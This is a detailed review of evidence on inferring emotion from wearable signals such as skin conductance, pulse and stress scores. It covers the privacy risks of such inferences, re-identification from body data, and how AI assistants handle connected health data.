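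Before training on emotion labels, one version of the model learned the general structure of pulse signals from more than 6,000 hours of recordings from 22 other participants. To check that this had worked, the team tested whether the model could recognise physical activity. In daily life, it distinguished moving from keeping still with an F1 score of 0.88, compared with 0.49 for random guessing. In the laboratory, it distinguished seven activities, including paced breathing and finger tapping, with a score of 0.64, compared with 0.14 for guessing. These scores average the F1 of every class, so a model cannot score well just by repeating the most common answer.

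The same model could not detect intense emotion in people outside its training data, and pretraining made no useful difference. All versions scored between 0.45 and 0.48, while random guessing scored 0.46 and always giving the more common answer scored 0.43.

Kunc and colleagues then tried personal calibration, which means fitting the model to one person's own signals and answers. They trained the model on the first 30% of each person's days, adjusted it on the next 20% and tested it on the rest. The score rose to 0.54, compared with 0.49 for random guessing on the same days. The gain was small but statistically significant. It disappeared when they added everyone else's data to the person's early days for training, with those models scoring between 0.44 and 0.47.

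On her first day, such a model would have no data from the user who typed "I'm fine" to her assistant. To reach even the modest personal score, she would have to answer questions about her emotions for a week or more, because that score used the first 30% of each participant's days in a four-week study. The next section discusses what collecting these answers means for her privacy.

The test's design made emotions hard to detect even if they do affect the pulse. A ten-second window contains only about a dozen heartbeats, far too few for the usual measures of heart rate variability (HRV). An earlier emotion detector also triggered many of the questions when it found a suspicious signal, so some of the "no" answers probably came from moments when body signals resembled those of emotion. Those moments would be harder to tell from the "yes" answers than randomly chosen ones. The participants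 were also healthy people of one nationality. A longer window, or a motion sensor to supply context, might improve the results.

### Garmin stress scores and reported stress

A consumer stress score covers much longer stretches of time, and it did little better. *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data* (Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues, 2025) compared students' survey answers with stress scores from a Garmin Vivosmart 4 watch. The students, all at Dutch institutions, wore the watch for 85 days and answered four surveys a day. One item was "I feel stressed right now", which they rated from 1 to 7. The watch, which had no EDA sensor, used heart rate, HRV and activity to compute a score from 0 to 100 every three minutes.

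The researchers averaged the watch's scores over the half hour around each survey. They kept only students with enough data, which left 730 for the stress analysis and 781 for a parallel analysis of tiredness. Their statistical model tested separately whether students who feel more stressed in general have higher scores, and whether a student's score rises when that student feels more stressed than usual. An assistant reading a watch would need to know the latter.

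On average, a student who reported one more point of stress than usual had a Garmin score 0.49 points higher. Going from the bottom to the top of the seven-point scale therefore corresponds to a rise of about three points out of 100. Time of day had a far larger effect, with scores about 19 points higher at midday and 23 points higher in the evening than in the morning. A rise of one standard deviation in reported stress went with a rise of 0.026 standard deviations in the watch's score. With 730 people, the researchers could distinguish this association from zero, but it is negligible in practice.

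They also tried 15 time windows, which lasted from 15 minutes to four hours and fell before, around or after the survey. The average effect ranged from 0.17 to 0.67 points, so a poorly chosen window does not explain the result.

The slope linking reported stress to the Garmin score varied widely between students, with a standard deviation of 1.29, more than twice its mean. If the slopes follow a bell curve, as the statistical model assumes, roughly 35% of students had a negative slope, so their watches tended to show less stress when they felt more. About one student in 40 would have a slope above 3. At a slope of 3, the score would be about 18 points higher when a student answered 7 on the survey than when they answered 1, which is still less than the usual difference between morning and midday.

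These differences help explain why Kunc and colleagues found a benefit from personal calibration and none from other people's data. If a racing pulse goes with stress in one person and with good moods in another, a model trained on both will learn very little. A personal model can learn either pattern. But the Garmin data suggest that even a personal pattern is usually weak, because momentary scores vary by around 20 points for reasons that reported stress does not explain.

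The same watches did better on other questions, so the students' answers were not random. When students rated their sleep one point higher than usual, the watch recorded about 20 more minutes of sleep, a standardised association of 0.26. Garmin's "body battery" score had a weak association with tiredness, in the expected direction (−0.082).

### What the skin conductance evidence adds

Kunc et al. and Siepe et al. tested heart signals, so their results do not show how well EDA works in daily life. Because EDA measures sympathetic activity more directly than heart signals do, one could reasonably expect it to do better.

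Evidence from outside the laboratory is limited. Google's Body Response algorithm, which uses EDA among other signals, beat randomly shuffled alarms by only a small margin over a week of ordinary life. Four datasets in the benchmark by Singh and colleagues come purely from daily life. EDA alone had the best arousal score in just one of them, ADARP, which has only 17 labelled segments in the published table. EDA tied with the combined signals in a study of hospital nurses, and the combined signals scored best in the other two. EDA's good record in the benchmark therefore comes mainly from laboratories and other staged settings.

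Labels in these everyday datasets are also imprecisely timed. For ADARP and DAPPER, the benchmark matched each answer to the signal from two hours before the question to 15 minutes after it. Skin conductance responses last seconds, and a person can be bored, startled and amused within two hours, but a single rating has to cover the whole period. Poor scores under these conditions are weak evidence of how well feelings could be inferred with well-timed labels.

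Even in a laboratory, psychological stress can be hard to tell from rest. In *Differentiating Physical and Psychological Stress Using Wearable Physiological Signals and Salivary Cortisol* (Kaya, Athanassopoulou and colleagues, 2026), six healthy adults rested on one day, cycled hard for 15 minutes on another, and took a version of the Trier test on a third. A chest sensor recorded their heartbeats, and a wristband recorded EDA and movement. A classifier then sorted ten-minute stretches into five states: rest, physical stress, psychological stress, and recovery from each kind of stress.

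Using only the wearable signals, the classifier was right 77.8% of the time. It did well on physical stress and the recovery from it, but classified half of the psychological stress periods as rest. This is understandable, because psychological stress produced much smaller responses. Average heart rate rose from 68 beats a minute to a peak of 176 during cycling, but only to 97 during the psychological stress test. Skin conductance peaked at 6.7 microsiemens during cycling and 1.8 during the test.

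The researchers also measured cortisol, a hormone that the body releases under stress, in saliva samples. Adding it raised overall accuracy to 94.4% and cut the share of psychological stress mistaken for rest to 17%. A watch cannot currently use this method. Cortisol peaked 40 to 60 minutes after the task began, and the team estimated values between samples along a straight line, so an estimate for a given moment could depend on a sample taken later. The study had six participants, so the percentages could also change considerably in a larger one. Still, the result suggests that some of the missing information is in parts of the body that wrist sensors do not reach.

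One participant in this study rated their stress as 6 out of 10 on the rest day and 4 on the test day. Kaya and colleagues suggest that something outside the laboratory had upset the person before the rest session. The classifier's labels were still based on the schedule, so classifying that person's rest day as "stress" would have counted as an error.

### Is the sensor wrong, or does it measure something else?

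Siepe and colleagues found signs of two explanations for why a watch's reading can differ from its wearer's own report. The watch may have measured the body badly, or it may have measured the body correctly while the wearer described something different.

About 57% of the Garmin scores fell between 0 and 25, the range that Garmin labels as rest, with a pile-up at exactly 25. Siepe and colleagues suspect that the company's software keeps scores in this range to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed, but they could not check because the formula is secret. Any such adjustment would weaken the link with reported stress, even if the heart data were good. Peeters and colleagues compared two EDA sensors on the same wrist and showed that the raw measurements can also be at fault.

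The students' answers have weaknesses too. Siepe and colleagues measured stress with a single question, and the average answer was 2.43 out of 7. When most answers are near the bottom of the scale, there is little variation for even a perfect sensor to detect. The study also excluded students with moderate or severe depression, so it may have missed some of the people whose stress varies most.

Other findings are hard to attribute to bad measurement. Siepe and colleagues cite an earlier study in which the same model of watch showed raised heart rate and stress for some time after a vaccination, even in people who reported no side effects. The watch had evidently detected a bodily response to the vaccine, so its stress reading was wrong only if "stress" means a feeling. Excitement can cause a similar mismatch between the reading and felt stress. Kunc and colleagues' model could detect movement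 from the pulse in everyday recordings, so noise had not destroyed the signal, but the model was almost unable to detect intense emotion in new people from the same recordings.

On balance, the second explanation, that body signals and self-reports measure different things, accounts for more of the evidence, although no study here cleanly separates it from the first. A study could do so by giving the same people a poor sensor and a good one, asking them well-timed questions, and comparing how closely each sensor's readings match their answers. If bad measurement is the main problem, a device like the optical ring should bring the readings much closer to the answers. If the second explanation is right, a better ring will record sweating and pulse more exactly, but researchers will still need to ask wearers what they felt.

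## Can a weak inference still invade privacy?

If a watch's stress readings are only loosely related to what its wearer feels, they may seem to threaten her privacy very little. A sceptic could put the argument like this:

1. People lose privacy only when someone learns something true about them.
2. Emotion estimates from wearables are barely better than chance.
3. So anyone who sees these estimates learns almost nothing true, and the wearer loses almost no privacy.

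The results of Kunc et al. and Siepe et al. support the second premise, at least for single readings from people the software doesn't know. But a company with access to a wearable usually has many readings and may also know what the wearer was doing at the time.

Inference risk is the risk that data shared for one purpose lets someone learn, or believe they have learned, something else about the person. Davis and Ruotsalo (2024), in *Physiological Data*, describe three kinds of use with different levels of this risk. Primary use keeps to the original purpose, such as tracking a workout by heart rate. Secondary use infers something new from the same data, such as the wearer's risk of a heart attack. Auxiliary use combines body signals with other data, and Davis and Ruotsalo consider it the most open to abuse. They imagine a news service that offers to recommend articles for its readers' well-being,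 then uses the readers' body signals to infer their private opinions of the articles.

### Does anyone have to learn something true?

Suppose a man opens a stranger's diary and can't read the language it's written in. He learns nothing, but the diary's owner could still reasonably object. Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which Davis and Ruotsalo discuss, helps explain why. On this view, a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which the person shared it. A watch that sent skin conductance readings to an advertiser could violate privacy by this standard even if the advertiser's software were useless.

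The sceptic still has a point, because most people would mind more if the man could read the diary. Accuracy affects how much a person loses, even if it doesn't determine whether someone has wronged them.

An observer can also learn something about a person from an unreliable inference. Just over half of the minutes that Google's Body Response algorithm flagged were false alarms, but wearers were about three times as likely to report stress in a flagged minute as in an average one. Lenient scoring accounts for part of that difference. A model with low average accuracy can also be reliable in a few cases. Davis and Ruotsalo point out that a model that classifies only a very small fraction of signals with high confidence may still reveal something a person wants to hide.

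### Many weak readings

Suppose a user talks to her assistant about work on some evenings and about her garden on others. Her skin conductance is higher on average when the subject is work, but only by 0.3 standard deviations, so the two sets of readings overlap heavily. If the software takes one reading from each topic, the probability that the work reading is higher is:

P = Φ(d / √2) = Φ(0.3 / 1.41) ≈ 0.58

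Here d is the difference measured in standard deviations, and Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. The √2 is there because both readings vary. At 58%, the software does little better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Averaging reduces random error. With n independent readings on each topic, the formula becomes P = Φ(d√n / √2), and 50 readings give Φ(1.5), or about 93%.

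Real errors are rarely independent, because readings from the same hot week or the same loose strap tend to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors within each topic have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average of n readings is (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n times that of a single reading, instead of 1 / n. For 50 readings and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 0.118 instead of 0.02, and the probability falls to about 73%.

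| Readings on each topic | Independent errors | Errors correlated at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58% | 58% |
| 10 | 75% | 69% |
| 50 | 93% | 73% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 75% |

With correlated errors, even an unlimited number of readings would not get past 75%.

Some confounders never average out, because they always accompany the thing being compared. If the user drinks coffee before she talks about work, or talks about it in a warmer room or at a busier time of day, more readings will only increase the software's confidence in the wrong explanation. Sensor errors can cause the same problem. Shao, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-site PPG*, recorded 20 people in daily life and found that even the best method misjudged heart rate by an average of 8.37 beats a minute on a watch, against 2.30 on an earring. Averaging would remove the random part of that error. But Ertin, Sugavanam and colleagues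 (2021), in *An Examination of the Feasibility of Detecting Cocaine Use Using Smartwatches*, found that their wrist sensor tended to read too low when the heart was beating fast, and averaging can't correct that. A daily medicine that shifts every reading equally cancels out when the software compares one person's readings across topics, but not when it compares two people.

Repeating the readings helps much less when the effect is as small as in the Garmin study. If two moments differed by two standard deviations in reported stress, the students' scores would differ by only about 0.05 standard deviations on average. Reaching 93% accuracy would take roughly 1,700 independent readings of each kind of moment. If the errors were correlated at 0.1, accuracy would never exceed 55%, however many readings were taken.

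Even when averaging works, it reveals a pattern over weeks rather than how the user felt on a particular evening. That pattern may be more sensitive than one evening's mood, for instance if it suggests that she dreads her job.

### Readings with a known trigger

An app that logs when each message appears can check whether a skin conductance response began in the window from one to five seconds later. Suppose the user has a response in 20% of such windows by chance, and that she responds to five of the six messages she gets from one person. The probability of at least five responses by luck is:

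6 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8 + 0.2⁶ ≈ 0.0016

The probability of this pattern arising by chance is about 1 in 600. Without the message times, the same rises in conductance would not suggest any link to this person. However, if the app searched 200 contacts for such a pattern, the probability of finding at least one by chance would be more than one in four.

The responses would suggest that these messages affect the user. They wouldn't indicate whether she feels love, dread or surprise, but the words in the messages might. Examiners also rely on context in "guilty knowledge" tests, where skin conductance has a long history, as Davis and Ruotsalo mention. The examiner presents several details of a crime and checks for a stronger response to the one that only someone involved would recognise. The sweat glands respond to many things, so the meaning of the response depends on the choice of question.

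Everyday context can do the same. In *From Wearable Data to Personalized and Actionable Health Insights*, Brown, Moon and colleagues (2026) had seven students log 269 activities and events over four weeks and displayed the entries alongside the students' watch data. One student's chart showed the largest reductions in stress on Thursday afternoons. The student explained that their weekly meetings ended then, a reason anyone with access to their calendar could have guessed.

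Sometimes an inference comes almost entirely from context. *Enhancing Interpretable, Transparent, and Unobtrusive Detection of Acute Marijuana Intoxication* reports that combining phone and Fitbit data detected self-reported intoxication better than either alone, but time of day was the model's most important feature. In *Passive data do not improve prediction or detection of alcohol consumption*, Langener, Haddox and colleagues (2026) studied people with major depression for 90 days and found that passively collected data added nothing useful beyond the timing of their drinking. A person's schedule may already reveal most of what a body signal would. To find out how much the signal reveals, researchers need to compare predictions made with and without it.

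### How a mood log calibrates the signal

Averaging can also make the inference less accurate if a person's signal moves in the opposite direction from the one the software is designed to detect, as with the students whose Garmin scores tended to fall when they felt more stressed. If the user's skin conductance were 0.3 standard deviations lower when she talked about work, software that picked the topic with the higher reading would be right 42% of the time from one reading per topic, but only 7% of the time from the average of 50 per topic.

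Her own mood entries could correct this. Each entry pairs a feeling with the signals recorded around the same time, so software can learn which way her body usually responds. The earlier formula gives a rough estimate that 50 stressed entries and 50 calm ones would show the right direction 93% of the time, if the difference is 0.3 standard deviations and the errors are independent. At four entries a day, evenly split, that would take 25 days.

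Software can then apply what it has learned to every stored reading, including those from months before she started the log. When she writes "anxious about the meeting" on a Friday, she reveals how she felt that day and makes her past and future body signals easier to read. Davis and Ruotsalo warn that users do not always understand what others can learn from such data, and the effect on old recordings is particularly easy to miss.

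In Brown and colleagues' study, students' average heart rate variability (HRV) fell by 6.61 to 13.22 milliseconds with activities they tagged as mindfulness. A fall in HRV usually suggests strain, so without the tags, software relying on that pattern could have mistaken meditation for stress. The study was too small to explain the fall, and it had no comparison group.

There is little evidence so far that calibration works well in daily life. In Kunc et al.'s study, calibrated models did only slightly better than guessing. A new medicine or a new watch could also make an old calibration inaccurate. A mood log increases the risk that someone could infer a person's feelings from her wrist data, but nobody has shown that a few weeks of entries would make this easy.

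### Being known and being misjudged

Being misjudged, which harms a person because others believe something false about her, is different from losing control of true information. Suppose the user who typed "I'm fine" really was fine, and the room was warm. The assistant might still record that she was stressed and had denied it. It could then treat her more cautiously, show her advertisements for therapy or pass the label to another company. If nobody told her about the label, she could not correct it. The participant in the ring study who read that their mindset was "more fragile" saw the claim and could explain that they had been travelling.

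As emotion detectors become more accurate, they misjudge people less often but reveal more of their private feelings. A perfect detector would leave its users no private feelings. A useless one would reveal nothing, yet it could still do harm if people trusted it. The sceptic's evidence of poor accuracy therefore suggests that exposure is less likely and misjudgment more likely.

A user deciding whether to share her signals has reason to care about both misjudgement and loss of privacy. The sceptic might reply that misjudgement is unfair but isn't a loss of privacy. That may be right by definition, but misjudgement can still harm her.

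### Identifying the wearer

Body signals can also help to identify the person they came from, even without a name attached. The evidence for skin conductance, or electrodermal activity (EDA), is weak. In *Slice it up*, Lange, Christen and colleagues (2023) took wristband recordings of the 15 people in the WESAD dataset, cut a short sample from each, and tried to match it to the rest of that person's recording. Using EDA alone, they found the right person 99% of the time when they compared the sample with slices of the same length, but only 6.7% of the time when they compared it with whole recordings, which is what guessing among 15 people would give.

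Each sample came from the same session as its match. Skin conductance drifts slowly, so the method may have recognised the session rather than the person. The slicing method also gave its best WESAD results when it accepted only identical matches, with a distance of zero. Two separate stretches of a noisy signal should almost never be identical, so unless rounding explains this, part of the sample may have remained in the data the team searched. Lange and colleagues also got perfect results with 10,000 synthetic people, but software had generated their data from the original 15 people.

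The pulse is a better identifier, at least among a few known people. In *Know Me by My Pulse*, Shao, Liang and colleagues (2025) used four-second pulse recordings from a research smartwatch to tell 26 volunteers apart, with 88% accuracy. Models trained only on recordings of people at rest failed when the people moved. An earlier study that the paper cites reached 98% accuracy within one session but 87.1% across two.

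The largest of these heart studies used electrocardiograms instead of a pulse sensor. *Learning Cardiac Features* (Thiebaud, Chauchat and colleagues, 2026) used exercise tests from 1,651 hospital patients and tested its software on patients whose data were not used in training. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common, was 1.0% for heartbeats from the same session. It rose to 5.6% across sessions for the 64 patients who had a later one, often about a year afterwards. Those results combined eight channels from electrodes on the body. A watch typically records only one channel, and the best single channel in the study had an error rate of 13.5% across sessions.

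An error rate of 5.6% may be good enough to check whether someone is who they claim to be. Searching for a person among 10,000 strangers is much harder, because the same rate would produce about 560 false matches from one heartbeat. Using many heartbeats should reduce that number.

Many other studies of heart signals use small public datasets. In *Linkage Attacks Expose Identity Risks in Public ECG Data Sharing*, Wang, Khatibi and colleagues (2025) report 85% accuracy with about 100 people, but their method wrongly matched 15.6% of the people it should have rejected as unknown. They combined five datasets, some of which covered only patients with a particular heart condition. Differences in disease or recording equipment may have been easier for the software to detect than differences between individuals.

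A wristband's motion sensor, which emotion software often uses to rule out exercise, may be the greater risk. *Sharing digital health data responsibly* (Nebeker, Samiei and Kumar, 2026) describes the WristPrint study, which re-identified people with 96% accuracy from one day of raw motion data. According to Lange and colleagues, WristPrint had 353 participants and more than 190,000 hours of recordings, so its evidence is much stronger than that for EDA.

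### Health, pregnancy and drug use

Wearables have been much better at revealing lasting traits and conditions than passing emotions. In *Beyond Sensor Data*, Erturk, Kamran and colleagues (2025) trained a model on hourly records from about 162,000 people who used Apple devices, covering 27 measures that included heart rate, steps and temperature during sleep. They combined it with an existing model of pulse signals and tested both on other people. They used the AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person or week with a condition than to one without it. The 58% in the example about work is the same kind of probability, and guessing would score 0.5.

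The combined model scored 0.92 for pregnancy and 0.76 for respiratory infection, compared with 0.80 and 0.63 for simple averages of the same measures together with age, sex and body mass index. The pulse model alone identified sex with a score of 0.997 and estimated age to within 2.9 years on average. It also did well at identifying people who took antidepressants. For medical history and medication, the researchers pooled each person's pulse recordings over the whole study, so these results show what repeated measurement can reveal about traits that stay the same. A watch may therefore help to reveal that its wearer is being treated for depression even if it can't tell whether she is upset at a given moment.

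*WavesFM* (2026) describes another model for wearable signals and reports scores of 0.91 for obesity, 0.77 for smoking and 0.72 for depression. A score of 0.72 is far from a diagnosis, but it could be enough for an advertiser to decide whom to target.

People can't foresee every later use of a recording. *Wrist Photoplethysmography Predicts Dietary Information* (2025) found some information about recent meals and how full people felt in pulse signals from an Apple study of physical activity and heart health. The participants had agreed to take part in research, but someone who shares a pulse signal with a fitness app is unlikely to expect that it could show when she has eaten.

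The evidence for drug detection is much weaker. Chapman, Gullapalli and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of individual and treatment characteristics on wearable sensor-based digital biomarkers*, monitored 36 hospital patients with a wristband and recorded 339 doses of opioid painkillers. Their best model had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 77% over 100-minute periods. Skin conductance became more variable after a dose, perhaps because opioids release histamine, which widens blood vessels and warms the skin. Other drugs can cause similar changes, and the model's specificity fell from 72% to 62% on days when patients also took non-opioid painkillers.

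These error rates would matter outside a hospital. Suppose an employer used the model on 1,000 periods, of which only 10 included an opioid dose. It would detect 8 of the 10 but also flag about 228 of the other 990. Only about 3% of its alarms would be right, so most of the workers it flagged would be wrongly suspected.

Errors may also be more common for some groups than others. Ertin and colleagues tried to detect cocaine use from wrist pulse data in 14 people who used the drug. Their software detected 86% of episades among White participants and 45% among Black participants. The sample was small, so these rates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 62% to 97% for White participants and 26% to 65% for Black participants. The researchers suspect that badly worn sensors caused much of the poor performance overall. If a larger study found the same gap, a clinic that used the software to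 decide whom to help would miss Black patients more often than White patients.

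## Which AI products receive these signals, and what do they do with them?

AI assistants rarely take readings straight from a sensor. The wearable's maker usually collects the readings and computes scores from them. It then shares some of the results with a health data store on the phone, such as Apple Health or Android's Health Connect. The assistant copies data from there if the wearer allows it.

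| Step | What it usually holds | Where an emotional reading can appear |
|---|---|---|
| Wearable and its maker's app | Sensor signals, scores and any moods the wearer logs | In a stress alert or a mood entry |
| Health store on the phone | The measures the maker shares, often without its own scores | Only if an app writes one there |
| AI assistant | A copy of the data types the wearer chose, plus her messages and other connected accounts | In a reply that interprets the data |
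| The assistant's memory | Notes drawn from conversations | In a note that shapes later chats |

### From the watch to the phone

Google's Body Response algorithm runs on the watch, so it can produce a stress reading before any data leaves the wrist. Google's app lists the results under "Mental wellbeing". Fitbit, which Google owns, also advertises notifications that remind wearers to log their emotions. Google can therefore end up with both a computed stress event and the wearer's own account of the same moment, which is the kind of paired data used to calibrate readings to an individual.

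Outside developers get less of this data. In a 2025 Fitbit forum thread, *I am building my own app to read these data*, shamtab asked how to get several readings from a Pixel Watch 2, including electrodermal activity (EDA). The reply was that neither Fitbit nor Health Connect supported EDA data. Unless Google has changed this since, an assistant that relies on Health Connect can read the wearer's heart rate but not skin conductance.

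OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, a help page from late November 2026, warns that some makers' proprietary scores may not transfer. Losing these scores reduces accuracy, even if it may sound good for privacy. An assistant that receives only the heart rates has to interpret them without the maker's precautions, such as Google's filter for exercise.

NiaHealth, a health company, has a connector that sends customers' records to ChatGPT or Claude. It tells customers that its own privacy policy and security controls no longer apply once the data arrives there.

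### Which devices record skin conductance

Google sells the best-documented consumer watches that record EDA all day. Google says its Pixel Watch 4 has a continuous sensor, and one of its help pages lists Body Response on the Fitbit Sense 2 and the Pixel Watch 2. The same page lists the Fitbit Charge 5, the Charge 6 and the original Sense only for EDA scans, which the wearer starts. Someone who starts a scan knows the device is measuring her, but a continuous sensor also records her when she isn't thinking about it.

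Other makers, including Garmin, Oura, Whoop and Samsung, have built their stress features mainly on heart signals. The Garmin watch in the Dutch student study had no EDA sensor. The Apple Watch records both heart rate and heart rate variability (HRV). A wearer who sees the word "stress" on a screen therefore can't tell from it which part of her body the device has measured.

A wearable's maker can change what the device infers after people buy it. In August 2026, Android Authority reported that Google would bring blood pressure trends to the existing Pixel Watch 3 and 4 as well as the new Pixel Watch 5. A maker could add emotion inference in the same way.

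### What the assistants' terms allow

ChatGPT users in the United States, including those on the free plan, can connect Apple Health, Health Connect and medical records. Data from Oura, Whoop or Garmin devices can reach ChatGPT through Apple Health or Health Connect.

OpenAI loosened its terms for this data in 2026. In January, *Introducing ChatGPT Health* described a separate space for health conversations, which OpenAI said it would not use to train its foundation models. In July, the company let ChatGPT draw on connected data in any conversation. Early testers had held more than 70% of their health conversations outside the separate space, according to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). The company still promised not to train on conversations that used the data, whatever the user's settings.

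That promise was no longer in place by 19 November. Under OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (2026), the company still doesn't train its foundation models on the synced data itself. But conversations that refer to it, "and content derived from it, may be used to improve our models", unless the user turns off model improvement.

The advertising terms changed too. In July, OpenAI said it would not target ads using the connected data or the conversations that used it. The November notice rules out ad targeting only with the synced data. This doesn't show that OpenAI uses the conversations for ads, but the notice doesn't include the earlier promise not to.

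Permission prompts also became less prominent. In July, ChatGPT asked by default before using connected data. By late November, the default was "Allow low-risk actions", which the menu lists after "Always ask" and "Allow read actions". This order suggests that ChatGPT can now read the data without asking each time, though OpenAI doesn't say so explicitly.

If a user disconnects her watch, OpenAI deletes the synced data within 30 days. Anything ChatGPT has already written about the data stays in her chat history until she deletes the conversation. ChatGPT doesn't create memories directly from synced data, but it can create them from conversations about that data. A remark that her heart rate has been high since she changed jobs could therefore remain after the readings are deleted.

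Anthropic made narrower promises when it launched a similar feature in January 2026. US subscribers to Claude's Pro and Max plans could opt in to connect Apple Health or Health Connect, and Anthropic said it does not train models on users' health data. HMP Global reported that the company also keeps shared health data out of Claude's memory. Claude can also receive body data through connectors from outside developers. One connector in its directory offers data from Garmin, Whoop, Oura and Apple Health, including HRV, and Anthropic warns users there that it does not control which tools developers make available.

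Google makes wearables and provides an AI assistant, so the data may never need to leave the company. Its Google Health app, which replaced the Fitbit app in 2026, includes an AI health coach and, according to Google, accepts data from Apple, Garmin, Samsung, Whoop and Oura devices. Premium subscribers can also let the coach use their medical records, a feature that Google's *Sync your medical records with the Fitbit app* describes as a preview. After two months with the app, Bhatia (2026) complained in *I've used Google Health for 2 months. Here's what I love* that its AI remembered too much and gave users too little control over their data. Google told a reporter that signing up for the coach includes explicit consent, according to TechRadar's *'Google Health Coach onboarding incorporates explicit consent'*.

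OpenAI's notice covers data about a user's "physical or mental health status", but it has no clause on whether ChatGPT may infer emotion.

### Reading emotion without an emotion feature

Suppose the user who typed "I'm fine" has connected her watch and her calendar to an assistant. At three in the afternoon, her heart rate was 94 beats a minute, compared with her usual 72 at that hour, and she had taken no steps. Her calendar showed a meeting with her manager then. The previous evening, she had asked for help wording a complaint about her workload.

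Together, these facts make a stressful meeting a reasonable guess, although each alone would reveal little about how she felt. She might instead have been excited, or had a coffee just before. A language model could write that the meeting seems to have upset her without using an emotion classifier or a score labeled "stress". Someone reading the product's feature list would not learn that it can do this.

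An assistant with access to body signals won't necessarily infer emotion from them. When researchers gave GPT-4 Turbo body signals without an instruction to use them, judges rarely saw its replies adapt to emotion. The instruction can come from the company or from the user, such as when she asks why she felt so tense last week. ChatGPT can also bring up a user's health first, because OpenAI lets it send updates when it detects a new trend in connected data.

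Under OpenAI's November notice, the assistant's written guess about her feelings has weaker protection than her heart rate of 94, though the guess is more sensitive and less certain. The heart rate is synced data, which the company doesn't use to train its foundation models. The sentence about her being upset is part of a conversation, which the company may use to improve its models if her settings allow.

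### Prototypes and a patent

Some systems are openly designed to read emotion. UbiMyTherapist, from the University of Ottawa, attracted attention in June 2026 as an AI therapist that uses a smartwatch. The university's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI* describes a "digital twin", a profile that combines a person's medical history and current emotional state with a database of psychological knowledge. Popa (2026) reported in *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds* that UbiMyTherapist detects distress and offers support before the user asks.

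The prototype in Al Ghoul (2026), *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution*, did much less than that. It accepted only typed messages and replied only when the user wrote first. Its emotion model used only the pulse signal from a smartwatch, and the user study did not include even that signal. The 24 participants played fictional people, such as a student before an exam or someone grieving for a friend, and Al Ghoul filled the emotion database with 30 days of simulated records to match each story.

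Participants chatted with four versions of GPT-4o and rated each one from 1 to 5. For personalisation, the plain model scored 1.75 and a version with a therapist-style prompt scored 3.38. Adding passages from a therapy textbook raised the score to 4.00. The full prototype, which also had the character's history and simulated emotions, scored 4.58.

The study added the history and the emotional records at the same time. Al Ghoul credits the last gain to both together, but all of it could have come from knowing that the character had lost a friend. The order of the tests may also have contributed to the gain, since 16 of the 24 participants used the full prototype last and nobody used it first. Five mental health professionals who read a small sample of the conversations saw less difference, giving the full prototype an average of 4.02 and the version with only a therapist-style prompt 3.82.

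In the university's announcement, Al Ghoul says the results confirmed that "integrating real-time emotional context makes a real difference". The study could not test this because it used no real-time emotional data. The same announcement lists live interventions triggered by a smartwatch as future work. The ring-based chatbot of Shimgekar and colleagues is further along, since real people used it with their own body signals.

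Two other research designs are more ambitious, at least in theory. *Towards an Empathetic and Meta-Cognitive Digital Therapy Framework* outlines Mindful-AI, which would give a language-model therapist the user's skin conductance, HRV and brain activity, along with the sentiment of their words. *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026) presents EmBot, in which a wearable triggers conversations with a language model. The researchers used EmBot to gather mental health experts' views and have not yet run a long trial.

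Meta has only patented its device so far, and the design relies mainly on sound. *Meta patented a wearable that listens all day to guess your feelings* (Toohey, 2026) summarises a report by the news site 404 Media. The device would record audio continuously and estimate the wearer's emotions from sighs, laughter and other vocal cues, with the stated aim of adjusting workout suggestions. It would also log the wearer's location, nearby objects and when they take medication. Meta may never build it, since companies patent many things they never sell. If it did, the microphone would also pick up people who had not chosen to wear the device, which a skin sensor can't do.

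### Brain recordings from sleep headbands

In November 2026, *Science* and the Pulitzer Center's AI Accountability Network reported that consumer neurotechnology companies had gathered tens of millions of hours of electroencephalography (EEG) from customers' wearables. EEG records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head. Several companies were using these recordings to train AI systems called "brain foundation models" and had not at first stated this clearly in their privacy policies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*.

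Interaxon, a Canadian company, makes the Muse headband, which people wear to meditate or track their sleep. Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026) reports that Interaxon trained a model on about 50,000 hours of users' recordings before its privacy policy disclosed the practice. *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI* (Bradbury, 2026) reports that the company changed the policy after journalists asked about it.

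Interaxon said it had removed names and email addresses. Researchers warned that this may not remove the privacy risk, and the re-identification studies of heart and motion signals give some reason to take the warning seriously.

Customers wore the headband to get a report on their own sleep or meditation, and they could not object to their recordings being used to train a model because they hadn't heard about it. In the company's defence, a model trained on thousands of nights of recordings learns what sleeping brains have in common, and it may improve the reports that customers paid for. No one has shown that the training exposed any particular sleeper.

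These reports contain no evidence that makers of EDA wristbands have done the same. They would have a similar reason to, because customers can supply far more data than researchers usually collect. Interaxon's recordings totaled more than twice as many hours as researchers gathered for UME, the academic model of skin conductance.

### What users gain

Many people want these products, and some of the benefits don't depend on reading emotion accurately. When a Pixel Watch 4 detects possible stress, it prompts the wearer to reflect on how they feel, and the watch and its app offer breathing exercises or suggest a walk. If the alert is false, the wearer loses a few seconds. *Real-Time Stress Monitoring, Detection, and Management in College Students* (2025) describes mHELP, a student app that pairs a watch's record of stressful moments with self-help activities and lets students book counselling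 or call an emergency line. A student who finds it hard to ask for help may benefit more from having the booking page next to the stress record than from the record's precision.

The professionals in Al Ghoul's study disagreed about whether wearable data would help in therapy. Some thought it could reveal triggers that occurred between sessions and that a client would struggle to remember. Others worried that clients would feel measured, or that noisy readings would distract from what the client wanted to discuss.

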